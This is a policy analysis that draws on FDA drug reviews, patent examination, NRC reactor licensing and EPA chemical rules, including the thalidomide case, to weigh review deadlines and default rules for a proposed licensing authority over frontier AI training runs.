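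The FDA has mostly met its deadlines. For new ingredients and biological products submitted in fiscal 2024, it decided 38 of 40 priority applications on time, and 27 of the 29 standard applications that it had decided or that were overdue. By 2018, the median review of a standard drug had fallen to 10.1 months, according to MPR News. The FDA's own figures are a little higher, partly because they include the time the company took when a drug needed more than one round of review. In fiscal 2025, its medians were 12.0 months for standard drugs and 8.0 months for priority drugs.

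Those medians exactly match the deadlines for new ingredients once the 60 days are included. The priority median has been 8.0 months in seven of the past ten years. The FDA evidently uses nearly all the time it has, so a legislature that sets a maximum should expect that maximum to become the normal length. A 12-month review would also be far too slow for the present pace of AI, since OpenAI's last two known base models were five to six months apart.

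### More reviewers or firmer deadlines?

Fees and deadlines were introduced together, so it is hard to tell which sped up the reviews. In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Mary Olson credits the fee programme as a whole with a 50% increase in review speed.

In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and their colleagues tried to isolate the effect of staffing on review times. They compared review times for 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000 with the number of FDA staff and the characteristics of the companies. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or industry.

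The number of FDA reviewers had already been growing quickly for about five years before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), because Congress had increased the agency's ordinary budget, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). The researchers concluded that this long rise in staff, rather than anything specific to the Act, had shortened reviews. "If you want more rapid assessment of new drugs, hire more people," said Mark Fendrick, one of the study's senior authors.

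The estimate that each 100 extra staff cut reviews by 3.3 months can't hold over a wide range. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, which at that rate would have cut reviews by nearly 45 months, more than the median review took. Staff numbers also rose while computers, trial methods and political pressure were changing, and a statistical comparison can only partly separate these influences.

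The staffing result also does not rule out an effect of deadlines. Carpenter's later work, which also accounts for staff numbers, found that deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. Most plausibly, the fees made faster reviews possible and the deadlines determined how fast they became.

Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, analysed 766 new drugs from 1979 to 2000 and found that larger companies got faster approvals, mainly because the FDA knew them from earlier applications and because it favoured the first drugs for a disease. A training authority would get to know its applicants quickly, since the same few companies would apply repeatedly.

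Extra staff might not help an AI licensing authority as much as they helped the FDA. Companies filed 157 original drug applications in fiscal 2025. With that many applications and too few reviewers, some applications must wait, and new reviewers can start on those immediately. If only pretraining needed a licence, OpenAI and Anthropic would each file two or three applications a year. The authority would have little backlog to clear, so hiring would shorten a review only if more people could usefully work on the same application at once.

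### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that made the deadlines look dangerous. They found that drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems more often than drugs it had approved at other times. In these cases, either the FDA added a black-box warning, its most prominent warning about a drug's risks, or the drug left the market.

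The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. Carpenter admitted them that summer but said the FDA's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He corrected the data and added more recent cases. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that in the revised analysis, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

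The link remained, but the ratio fell from nearly five to three. These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few reclassified cases could change the ratio considerably.

The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues is a better test. Using 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, they first estimated how likely a drug was to be approved in each month of its review if it had not been approved already. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, this likelihood rose about eightfold between the fourth month and the sixth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before the Act.

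Standard drugs provide a useful check because their review deadline changed from 12 months to 10. Approvals were unusually common in the twelfth month under the old deadline, and became much more common in the tenth month after the change. The drugs themselves can't easily explain this shift, because nothing about them would have made them ready for approval two months sooner.

The researchers then followed 337 drugs that companies had submitted between 1993 and 2006. They adjusted for the disease, the year, whether the drug had priority, how many drugs already treated the same disease, and how many earlier approvals the company had. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with the rest. They also had more safety alerts.

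One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review and would have caused more trouble whenever the FDA approved them. The researchers adjusted for novelty and disease, which deals with some of this. They also compared the drugs with others that the FDA had approved at the same point in the review before the Act, when there was no deadline at that point, and got similar results. Still, nobody assigned drugs to a deadline at random, and safety withdrawals are rare, so the sizes of these effects are much less certain than their direction.

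Carpenter and colleagues explain why reviewers make mistakes near the deadline, even after most of a year, by pointing to the different penalties for missing a deadline and approving a bad drug. A missed deadline is immediately visible and puts the agency's funding at risk, while a bad approval may take years to come to light, if it ever does. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter adds that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to press the FDA as the date approaches.

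In the last weeks of a review, the FDA also settles the wording of warnings and the plan for managing a drug's risks. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that these get too little attention when the deadline is close. In a training licence, the corresponding work would be setting the conditions, such as how the developer must protect the model from theft or when it must pause the run for tests. An authority could reserve time for that work by setting an earlier internal date for its scientific conclusions, much as the FDA does with its late-cycle meeting, but the FDA's experience suggests that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

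Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines could still do more good than harm if they get useful drugs to patients soon enough, so these findings don't show that drug reviews should go back to taking three years. Their evidence is about decisions in the final two months, and most of the drugs in that group had no severe safety problem.

### Less time per patent

A deadline does not necessarily reduce the hours reviewers spend on a case, because they may start sooner or there may be more reviewers. The best evidence on what happens when they do spend fewer hours on each case comes from patents.

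In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used a US Patent Office rule that expects examiners to finish an application in 10 to 15% less time each time they rise a grade. Their 2014 working paper lists the hours allowed for patents on artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. A junior examiner gets 45.1 hours for each application, while one seven grades higher gets 23.4.

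The researchers followed individual examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications that the office closed between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners don't simply receive better ones. Promotions come at irregular intervals, and some pay rises don't change the time allowance. This let the researchers separate the effect of having less time from those of experience and higher pay.

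Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer of the rejections that take the most work, and granted more patents. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that as the time allowed per application fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Inventors who won a US patent from a more hurried examiner were less likely to get one for the same invention in Europe or Japan, where the offices spend more on each application.

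This is stronger evidence than the drug studies because the sample is much larger and the assignment is close to random. But whether time pressure leads to wrong approvals or wrong refusals depends on who has the burden of proof. The Patent Office must grant a patent unless the examiner can give a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant it. In drug regulation, the company has to prove its case, and a reviewer with unanswered questions can refuse. Time pressure would therefore produce approvals if an AI authority had to prove that a training run was dangerous, but if the developer had to prove that the run was safe, hurried reviewers could protect themselves by refusing, and might reject good applications.

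The patent system also shows that a long review need not be thorough. An applicant can wait several years for a final decision, but the examiner spends an average of 19 hours on the application. For much of the wait, nobody is working on it. An authority that could avoid such waits might give each training application far more attention than a patent application gets and still answer within weeks.

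### How far the comparison with AI goes

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether the FDA's approach would suit frontier AI. They call it approval regulation, in which a company must carry out tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. They think the conditions for it may not yet exist in AI, but don't regard the obstacles as permanent.

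They mention large training runs among the activities that might need approval. A drug that never reaches the market endangers almost nobody, but thieves could steal and use an unreleased AI model. Smith wanted licences before release to address this kind of early risk.

The FDA follows a drug's trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, which gives it an advantage when the final file arrives, because it has known about the drug for years. This starts with an initial application, which the agency has 30 days to review before the first human trial can begin. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the system's cost comes from the trials rather than the decision. An AI authority with staff inside the companies could similarly learn a lot before an application arrived, and use the formal review for the remaining questions. If it first heard of a model when the developer filed, it would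 have to learn everything during the review, while the chips sat idle.

FDA reviewers also know which harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, is a common side effect, and doctors have spent decades learning to measure it and predict its course. With enough patients in a trial, statisticians can estimate how often it will occur. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet do this for the catastrophic risks of AI, where the worst events have never happened and testers may not have imagined them. They regard this mismatch as perhaps the most important obstacle. It also limits what a longer review can achieve, since extra months help much less when the reviewer has no suitable test to run.

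A drug also stays the same from the FDA's review to its use by patients. AI developers keep modifying their models, and outsiders add software that can make them more capable, so it is harder to say when a change is large enough to count as a new product. If every modification needed its own approval, the authority would have to handle the many post-training licences that a pretraining-only rule avoids. Without any new approvals, though, the original one could soon describe a model that no longer existed.

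Other features of the AI industry suit approval better. Few companies can afford frontier training runs, which use so much computing power that data-centre operators could help an authority detect unlicensed ones. A company that expects to apply again also has a reason to behave well, because a good reputation with the regulator can shorten its next review. Drug companies have this incentive because their profits depend on a steady supply of new products, and AI companies depend on new models at least as much.

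An authority might try to save time by approving a run now and asking for some of the evidence later. The FDA often does this, with mixed results. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs it approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies and had submitted another eight for review. Once a company has its approval, it has much less reason to hurry. The FDA can at least take a drug off the market if a late study has bad results. The equivalent power for an AI authority would be to stop a run partway through or restrict the finished model.

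Governments could take a long time to learn how to run a licensing system. The FDA's approval system took most of a century to develop. Its first drug law, in 1906, let the government remove products from the market but not approve them in advance, and later improvements depended on advances in statistics and the study of clinical trials. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments might learn from lighter rules, such as registration and reporting requirements, and apply the lessons in later reforms. If that took even ten years, each leading developer would train 20 to 30 base models in the meantime at its present pace. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could come first and be very hard to recover from, so they add that the most catastrophic risks may call for stricter regulation from the start.

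## Why do reactor reviews take years, and how far can they be shortened?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges a reactor before anyone builds it, using drawings, calculations and tests of individual parts, whereas the FDA judges drugs that volunteers have already taken in trials. Reviewers of an application to train a frontier AI model would be in a position similar to the NRC's.

Five reactor designs that the NRC certified between 1997 and 2014 each took 7.5 to 9.6 years from filing to certification, according to *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018), a report by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Two recent construction permits took about two years each, but they settled less than a certification does, so the real improvement is smaller than the difference between these figures.

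### From application to permit

A design certification approves a reactor design without tying it to a site. A construction permit lets a company build a plant at a specific site, but the company needs a separate operating licence to start the reactor.

Companies usually talk to NRC staff for years before they file. Once an application arrives, the staff take about two months to check that it is complete enough to review. They then examine the plant's safety and its effects on the environment.

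In the safety review, engineers compare the design with the NRC's rules, run their own calculations, inspect the company's documents and send it written questions. They write up their findings three times (Finan 2025, *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*). The draft evaluation may leave important questions open, the advanced one has only minor points left, and the final one gives the staff's full conclusions. An independent panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also examines the design.

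The commissioners who head the agency must then hold a hearing on a construction permit, even if nobody objects. An Idaho National Laboratory analysis cited by Finan found that these mandatory hearings typically delayed a licence by about six months and brought little benefit. Opponents can force a second, contested hearing if they raise a specific objection and support it with facts or expert opinion. After the hearings, the commissioners vote.

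The test throughout is whether there is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2024), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, describes this standard in its guide to licensing. The NRC has said that it does not mean zero risk. A training authority would need a similar standard, because reviewers who must rule out every risk can always ask for another test.

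### Six years for NuScale

NuScale Power designed a small reactor that relies on gravity and natural circulation to cool its core. The company first approached the NRC in April 2008, according to IEER (2023), a research institute critical of the design, and applied for certification on December 31, 2016. The dates below come mainly from the NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*.

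| Step | Date completed |
|---|---|
| NRC receives the application | 6 January 2017 |
| NRC accepts it for review | 23 March 2017 |
| Preliminary evaluation and first questions | 16 April 2018 |
| Draft evaluation, and the advisory committee's review of it | 12 July 2019 |
| Advanced evaluation | 12 December 2019 |
| Advisory committee's second review | 31 July 2020 |
| Final evaluation | 28 August 2020 |
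| NRC publishes the certification as a regulation | 19 January 2023 |

The NRC staff had promised to finish the safety review in 42 months and finished 11 days early. But the regulation that made the approval final, the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), came out almost 29 months later. The whole process took six years from filing, which is faster than the earlier certifications, but by much less than the 42-month figure suggests.

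NuScale's application ran to more than 12,000 pages, and the company gave the NRC's auditors over two million pages of supporting material, according to a company announcement on Business Wire. The first phase of the review took 115,000 hours, or about 60 people working full time for 13 months. The average for six design certifications was 179,395 staff hours, or roughly 100 working years, according to the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025).

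NuScale said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour. In 2018, it expected to pay the NRC $67 million to $77 million in fees, or about 15% of $500 million, including $12 million for discussions before it filed. As with new drugs, producing the evidence cost the applicant far more than the regulator's fees for reviewing it.

### Waiting for the applicant

Much of the trouble came from NuScale's unfinished design. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) reports that when NuScale applied, it had not completed the piping design or finished testing a new kind of valve in the emergency cooling system. The tests took place during the review and led to numerous design changes, which NuScale had to analyse and the NRC staff had to check.

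In its review of NuScale's reactor design, the NRC kept a list of 29 especially difficult issues. One was whether a nuclear chain reaction could restart after an accident because boron, which absorbs neutrons, had moved to the wrong part of the cooling water. NuScale was still changing the design in the spring of 2020, more than three years into the review, which delayed the end of the advisory committee's second review from 23 June to 31 July.

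The NRC proposed that NuScale answer written questions within 30 days. The company asked for 60 days to give better answers, and met that limit about 70% of the time. Many of the late answers concerned difficult issues, and some of the delays prevented the staff from finishing draft chapters on how the reactor would behave in an accident.

The staff also criticized their own work. They had divided the application among separate technical branches, so reviewers didn't always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole plant and sometimes spent too long on minor risks. They sent written questions when an audit might have settled the matter sooner.

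The 42 months can't be divided neatly between the two sides, because reviewers could work on other chapters while they waited. But a single round of questions with a 60-day limit lasts as long as the interval between Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. AI developers might answer faster, since they can run many tests in hours or days, but a question that required a new training experiment could still take weeks.

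The Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* lists three technical issues that were still open when the staff approved the design after this long review, including the stability of the steam generator. Whoever wanted to build the plant would have to resolve them. The institute, which favours nuclear power, also counts 17 exemptions that NuScale needed because the NRC had written its rules for large conventional reactors.

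The safety review of NuScale's next design, the US460, took 22 months, two fewer than planned. By then the staff knew the company and its technology. NuScale had also applied for a standard design approval, which is less final than a certification and can be granted by the staff without a vote of the commissioners.

### Hermes and Kemmerer

Kairos Power's Hermes is a small test reactor in Tennessee that is cooled by molten salt and produces no electricity. TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, is a full commercial power station with a sodium-cooled reactor. The planned and actual review times for both come from the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*. The last column shows time from the date each company first filed.

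| Project | Approval | Planned safety review | Actual safety review | Filing to final approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale | Design certification | 42 months | 41 months | 72 months |
| Hermes | Construction permit | 21 months | 18 months | 26 months |
| Kemmerer | Construction permit | 27 months | 18 months | About 24 months |

The NRC measures its published review times from the staff's acceptance of an application to the final safety evaluation. Hermes spent two months in filing and acceptance before that period and another six in the hearing and vote after it. Kemmerer's permit came three months after its safety evaluation. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) nevertheless says the Kemmerer permit took 18 months. An AI authority could also make its reviews look shorter by counting only part of the process, so a law that sets a deadline should state which events start and end the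 count.

Kairos had worked with NRC staff since March 2018, more than three years before it applied to build Hermes, and BIC Magazine's *NRC accepts Kairos nuclear construction application* credits those discussions for the short 21-month schedule. Kairos then applied to build Hermes 2, a plant with two similar reactors. That safety review took 10 months instead of the planned 14 and used 43% fewer resources than the NRC had estimated, partly because staff could reuse environmental information from the first review.

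The mandatory hearing for Hermes lasted about four months. For Hermes 2, the commissioners worked mainly from written documents and finished in 10 weeks.

The Kemmerer review was fast mostly because the NRC changed the order of work. Managers, lawyers and the advisory committee used to review the evaluation one after another, which sometimes took up about a third of the schedule. Finan describes how the NRC had them work at the same time, while the staff were still completing the text. This cut the planned interval between the advanced and final evaluations from nine months to four. Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) reports that the environmental review, which ran alongside, took 16 months, eight fewer than planned.

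According to NucNet, TerraPower credited a complete application, its own quick answers, the NRC's staff, support from Congress and presidential orders. TerraPower had an interest in praising its own application, but the NuScale case suggests that completeness matters a lot.

Working in parallel shortens the total review time without requiring reviewers to spend fewer hours on the evidence, so it shouldn't carry the same risks as giving patent examiners less time. But if someone finds a serious problem late, several teams may have to redo their work. Parallel work also saves less time each time an agency uses it, and once all the reviews run together, the whole process takes as long as the slowest one.

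Neither permit allows the company to operate its reactor, which partly explains why these reviews were shorter than NuScale's. A training authority could similarly approve a run first and leave questions about release for later. This would work less well for AI, because a model can pose risks before release, through theft or use inside the company, while a half-built reactor without fuel cannot emit radiation. The first review would have to cover those early risks.

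### An 18-month limit

Congress encouraged faster reviews with the ADVANCE Act of 2024. It told the NRC to license reactors efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Congress also reduced the hourly rate that developers of advanced reactors pay for NRC staff time. Since October 2025, they have paid $148 an hour for certain work instead of $318.

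Donald Trump went further in Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 (*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Federal Register, 2025). He accused the NRC of drawing out reviews to collect more hourly fees, and told it to replace its non-binding schedules with fixed deadlines. Under the order, the NRC may take at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and at most 12 months on an application to keep an existing one running. Caps on its hourly fees are meant to enforce these deadlines.

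The 18-month deadline runs from the first required step in the process to the final decision, so it includes stages that the NRC's published schedules leave out. Hermes and Kemmerer would both have missed it. The order allows the deadline to be paused only when the applicant is at fault.

To carry out the order, the NRC had to rewrite much of its rulebook by 23 November 2026. In May, it had 33 sets of rules in progress, compared with the usual three to six a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that some final rules might miss the deadline. POWER Magazine reported that the fee rule was still a proposal then. In July, the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026) calls it possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

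Several smaller changes became final in the autumn. One lets applicants use test results from government demonstration reactors. Another changes contested hearings, which often took years. The NRC now aims to finish most of them in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). It will also start a hearing soon after accepting an objection, instead of waiting for its staff to finish their technical review.

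The hearing rule may be the most sobering of these reforms for AI. After two years of political pressure for speed, the NRC's target for the simplest contested case is still about six months, roughly the time between two OpenAI base models. If outsiders could challenge a training licence before the run began, a single objection might delay the run for longer than the technical review did.

### Independence and safety

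One objection to the order is that it makes the NRC a promoter of the industry it regulates. The order directs the agency to include "facilitating nuclear power" in its mission and to weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety. It involves the president's budget office and a team from DOGE, his cost-cutting programme, in rewriting the rules. It also orders staff cuts, although it allows the teams that license new reactors to grow.

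In defence of the order, Congress had already told the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power, and a regulator that considers only the risks of approval will tend to reject too many applications. On the order's first anniversary, the NRC said it was now "built for speed without sacrificing safety" (NRC (2026)). That statement is weak evidence, because an agency under presidential orders to go faster would be expected to make it.

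The order cut the advisory committee to the minimum that the law requires, and a rule announced in November limits it to significant safety questions, such as those that novel designs raise. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supporting the change. Narrowing the committee's work could be sensible, since it had already skipped meetings on NuScale's less risky systems and the staff thought this worked well. But the same staff credited the committee with improving their review, so a smaller committee could also miss things.

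The NRC may also lack the staff to review applications faster. In a 2023 audit, GAO, the investigative office of Congress, recommended that the NRC measure how well it was recruiting and keeping the staff it needed to license advanced reactors. More than two dozen developers are now in discussions with the NRC. Broad staff cuts could drive away experienced reviewers even if the licensing teams are exempt.

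NuScale's review shows what an 18-month limit might do in a difficult case. If the limit had run from the day the NRC accepted the application, it would have expired in September 2018, ten months before the staff finished their draft evaluation. The staff would then have had to refuse the application, approve it with major questions open, or suspend the deadline on the grounds that the unfinished design was NuScale's fault. NuScale might also have responded to the limit by finishing the design before filing, which would have shortened the official review without necessarily producing a reactor any sooner.

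It is too early to know whether the faster reviews have been worse. Finan argues that the NRC saved time without changing the substance of its evaluations, and the rearranged schedule at Kemmerer fits that view. But Finan's report comes from an organisation that wants more reactors, and Kemmerer has no operating record to check against. Carpenter and colleagues could study hurried drug approvals because hundreds of drugs went on sale and some proved harmful. There are few reactors, and serious accidents are so rare that a decline in review quality could go unnoticed for decades.

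### Borrowing from Canada

An international AI authority would have to combine the work of experts from several countries. Reactor regulators already do this to a small extent. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, has applied to build a small reactor, the BWRX-300, at Clinch River in Tennessee. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission examined the design first, and staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission are drawing on its analysis and findings.

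The NRC planned to finish its Clinch River safety review in just under 17 months, compared with 19 in the revised schedule for Kemmerer. Finan thinks the Canadian work may have helped the staff plan for an earlier draft. But the interval between the advanced and final evaluations is also three months shorter than Kemmerer's, which is more than enough to account for the difference in the totals. The Clinch River site also already had an early permit. So the schedules give no clear evidence that cooperation saved time overall.

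This cooperation is also limited. Canada's regulator shares what it has learned, but the NRC makes its own decision under American law, and neither country has to wait for the other or accept its verdict. An international authority that required both American and Chinese experts to approve a training run would need them to agree on the tests and the standard of proof, and a disagreement could stop the process.

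Reviewers would also have a harder time getting access to information. The United States and Canada are allies, and a company that wants to sell reactors in both countries has good reason to let their regulators exchange documents. An AI developer would be much less willing to show its training methods to officials from a rival country. An authority could have each country's experts examine that country's companies and share only the results, but the other countries would then have to trust the results or find a way to verify them.

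### Decades of use

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that a reactor design stays in use far longer than an AI model. The NRC recently extended the life of a design certification from 15 years to 40, so an 18-month review takes less than 4% of that time. One certified design can also serve many plants, while a training licence would normally cover one run. If a base model has about six months before its successor arrives, a review taking 4% of that time would last about a week.

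That exaggerates the difference somewhat, because customers may keep using a model after a better one exists. Still, an AI developer that waited 18 months for each licence would fall about three base models behind a competitor that did not have to wait. The nuclear industry can accept a review that long because its designs change slowly and its plants take years to build.

Reactor companies can also build during the review. TerraPower began non-nuclear construction at Kemmerer before it had its permit, so some of the review caused no delay. An AI developer could likewise finish its data centre while the first training run there was under review. But by the second run, the building and the chips would be ready, and little useful construction would be left.

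Finally, reactor reviewers have better tools for judging a plan than AI reviewers do. They can calculate how heat and neutrons will behave in a core that nobody has built, and they can ask for a valve to be tested on its own. An AI reviewer can forecast pretraining loss but can't calculate which dangerous skills a model will acquire. The closest substitute is probably a smaller version, like the Hermes reactor that Kairos is building to collect data for a larger commercial one. An AI developer could train a smaller model first and submit the results, although some abilities might appear only in the full-sized model.

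## What should happen when a deadline passes without a decision?

A deadline has little effect unless missing it has consequences. If the FDA is late with a drug review, the company keeps waiting, and Congress may hold the delay against the agency. An AI developer with a cluster of chips ready would want a stronger remedy, for example the right to start training once the deadline passes. A licensing law has to specify whether an application that is undecided at the deadline is approved, denied or still pending.

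### Four defaults

Under deemed approval, an application is approved if the deadline passes without a decision. Under affirmative approval, training may not start until the reviewer approves it, however long that takes. Under automatic refusal, a missed deadline means the application is refused, and the applicant has to appeal or file again. The remaining option, a stay that lapses, lets the developer go ahead unless the authority orders a halt, and each halt ends on a fixed date unless the authority renews it and gives reasons.

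| Default | Likelier mistake | Who gains from stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | A dangerous run starts because nobody finished the review | The developer |
| Affirmative approval | A safe run waits for months | Rivals, opponents of the run, reviewers who fear blame |
| Automatic refusal | A safe run goes back to the start of the process | The same groups, and an authority that would rather not explain itself |
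| Stay that lapses | A dangerous run resumes because the authority could not justify a renewal in time | The developer, while a halt is running out |

Automatic refusal can be better for applicants than endless waiting, even though it seems the harshest of these options, because it gives them a decision that a court can review. For this reason, French administrative law long treated two months of official silence as a refusal. A 2013 law made silence mean acceptance in principle, with a long list of exceptions.

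Which mistake is worse depends on how many of the undecided applications are dangerous. Call that share p. Let H be the harm from a dangerous run and D the cost of holding up a safe one until the review ends. Deemed approval costs pH per application on average, and making everyone wait costs (1 − p)D, so deemed approval is the better rule only if

p < D / (D + H)

If a dangerous run would do 1,000 times as much harm as a safe run loses by waiting, deemed approval is worse once more than about one in 1,000 undecided applications is dangerous. Nobody knows the real values, but applications still open at the deadline will tend to be the difficult ones, so the dangerous share is probably higher among them than among applications in general. The power to stop a run after it has started reduces the harm a dangerous run would do, which makes deemed approval easier to defend.

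### Sixty days for thalidomide

From 1938 to 1962, American drug law used deemed approval, meaning a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days of the company filing its application. Companies filed over 6,000 applications in the first nine years and 13,000 by 1962, according to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*.

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960 and later described the system in recollections the agency has published. About a dozen medical officers reviewed the applications, several of them half-time. If 1960 was a typical year, each would have had nearly 40 applications. A drug was approved if the deadline passed without a decision, even if the reviewers had just forgotten the date, so they got a reminder on the 59th day of every review. Kelsey had heard that one drug was still approved because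 of a forgotten deadline.

Kelsey's second assignment was thalidomide, a sleeping pill sold in Europe since about 1957. Her supervisors thought it would be easy for a beginner. The American distributor, Merrell, had filed on 12 September, according to Warsh (2018). The chemist on the case found mistakes in the translations from German, and the pharmacologist had doubts about how the body absorbed the drug. Kelsey thought many of the 30 or so doctors' reports read more like testimonials than scientific studies.

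None of this proved that thalidomide was dangerous, and Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that Kelsey would have needed such proof to reject it. Her friend Barbara Moulton, who had worked at the FDA, told her that a reviewer could instead declare an application incomplete. The company would then have to supply more information, and the review period would start over. Kelsey sent her letter on 10 November, the 59th day of the review.

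WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) reports that the clock restarted several times. Merrell had dozens of sales representatives waiting, and its contact man phoned Kelsey repeatedly. In January he complained to her superiors and suggested a different reviewer. A few weeks later, she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor who suspected that long-term use of thalidomide damaged the nerves. Without Kelsey's November letter, the drug could have gone on sale about seven weeks before the journal printed that warning.

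News of the birth defects came later still. Merrell withdrew the application in spring 1962, about 18 months after the 60-day review began. Thalidomide harmed an estimated 10,000 babies in more than 40 countries (Los Angeles Times, 2015).

The rule worked here only because Kelsey, a new reviewer, used a loophole and held out against pressure. She says the letters had to list specific faults, and that it wasn't "sporting" to save an objection for the next round. Less scrupulous officials could have used the same letters to put off a decision indefinitely.

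### A new default in 1962

Congress reversed the rule that October. According to an FDA history, drug applications now required an affirmative decision instead of taking effect automatically unless the FDA intervened. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* gave the agency 180 days to either approve a drug or offer the company a hearing on whether to refuse it. The law also set time limits for the hearing. If everyone used all the time allowed, a contested refusal would take over a year, not counting the hearing itself.

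But if the FDA missed the 180-day deadline, the drug stayed off the market. The law also let the agency and the company agree on more time, and a company that expected a refusal had little reason to insist on the deadline. By the late 1980s, the median review took 29 months, nearly five times the statutory period.

The change of default doesn't fully explain why reviews became longer. The same Act required companies to prove that their drugs worked, so applications grew. Kelsey remembered the thalidomide file as four volumes, each the size of a city phone book, whereas later files ran to 150 or 200 volumes. Reviews would have become longer under either rule, but the new one let reviewers take the extra time without having to cite a fault every 60 days, as the old one would have required.

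### New chemicals after 2016

American chemicals law went through the same reversal more recently. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the period to 180 days. If it took no action in that time, the company could start production.

GAO found in 2005 that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data, so EPA officials mostly estimated a chemical's risks by comparing it with similar ones. They had acted to reduce the risks of roughly one in ten of about 32,000 new chemicals. This default didn't require anyone to establish which of the others were harmless, though some surely were.

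In June 2016, Congress required the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before production could begin. The review period stayed at 90 days, with a possible extension to 180. If the agency misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee unless the company caused the delay. The agency still has to finish the review, and the company has to wait until it does.

GAO reported in 2023 that since 2017 the EPA had typically completed fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days. Before 2016, the deadline was a real limit because a company could start once it passed unless the EPA acted. GAO attributed many of the missed deadlines to poor workforce planning. The EPA had more work to do on each chemical and had not determined what staff it would need.

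As with drugs, Congress changed the workload and the default together, so we can't tell from the record how much each contributed. The refund is a weak penalty. The fee is in the tens of thousands of dollars, which matters little to the agency and may be much less than a company loses in a few months without its product. A training licence fee would have to be very large for a refund to cover the cost of idle chips.

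In one respect, chemical review is a closer parallel to AI licensing than drug review is, because EPA reviewers also have to judge something new mainly from what they know about similar things. When that evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on what happens by default.

### Permission to begin an experiment

Kelsey kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but some American patients still received it because Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical trials. The company needed no permission to do this at the time. The 1962 Act therefore let the government require reports of animal tests and, in most cases, the subjects' consent before a company could try a drug on people.

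Under the present rule, a company may begin human trials 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency orders a clinical hold. For a first trial, the grounds for a hold include an unreasonable risk to the volunteers, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk. The FDA can therefore stop a trial because evidence is missing. It can also impose a hold after the trial has begun.

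Once a trial is on hold, the company answers the FDA's objections, and the agency has 30 days to reply to a complete answer. If the deadline passes without a reply, the trial stays on hold until the agency allows it to proceed. A trial can therefore proceed without a reply only if the FDA has not found a problem.

This is the nearest existing parallel to a training licence, because it covers an experiment rather than a product. It suits AI in some ways, since the reviewer works from early evidence and a plan, the developer gets a date it can rely on, and the authority can intervene later. A training run of three to four months would leave time to continue the review after the run had started.

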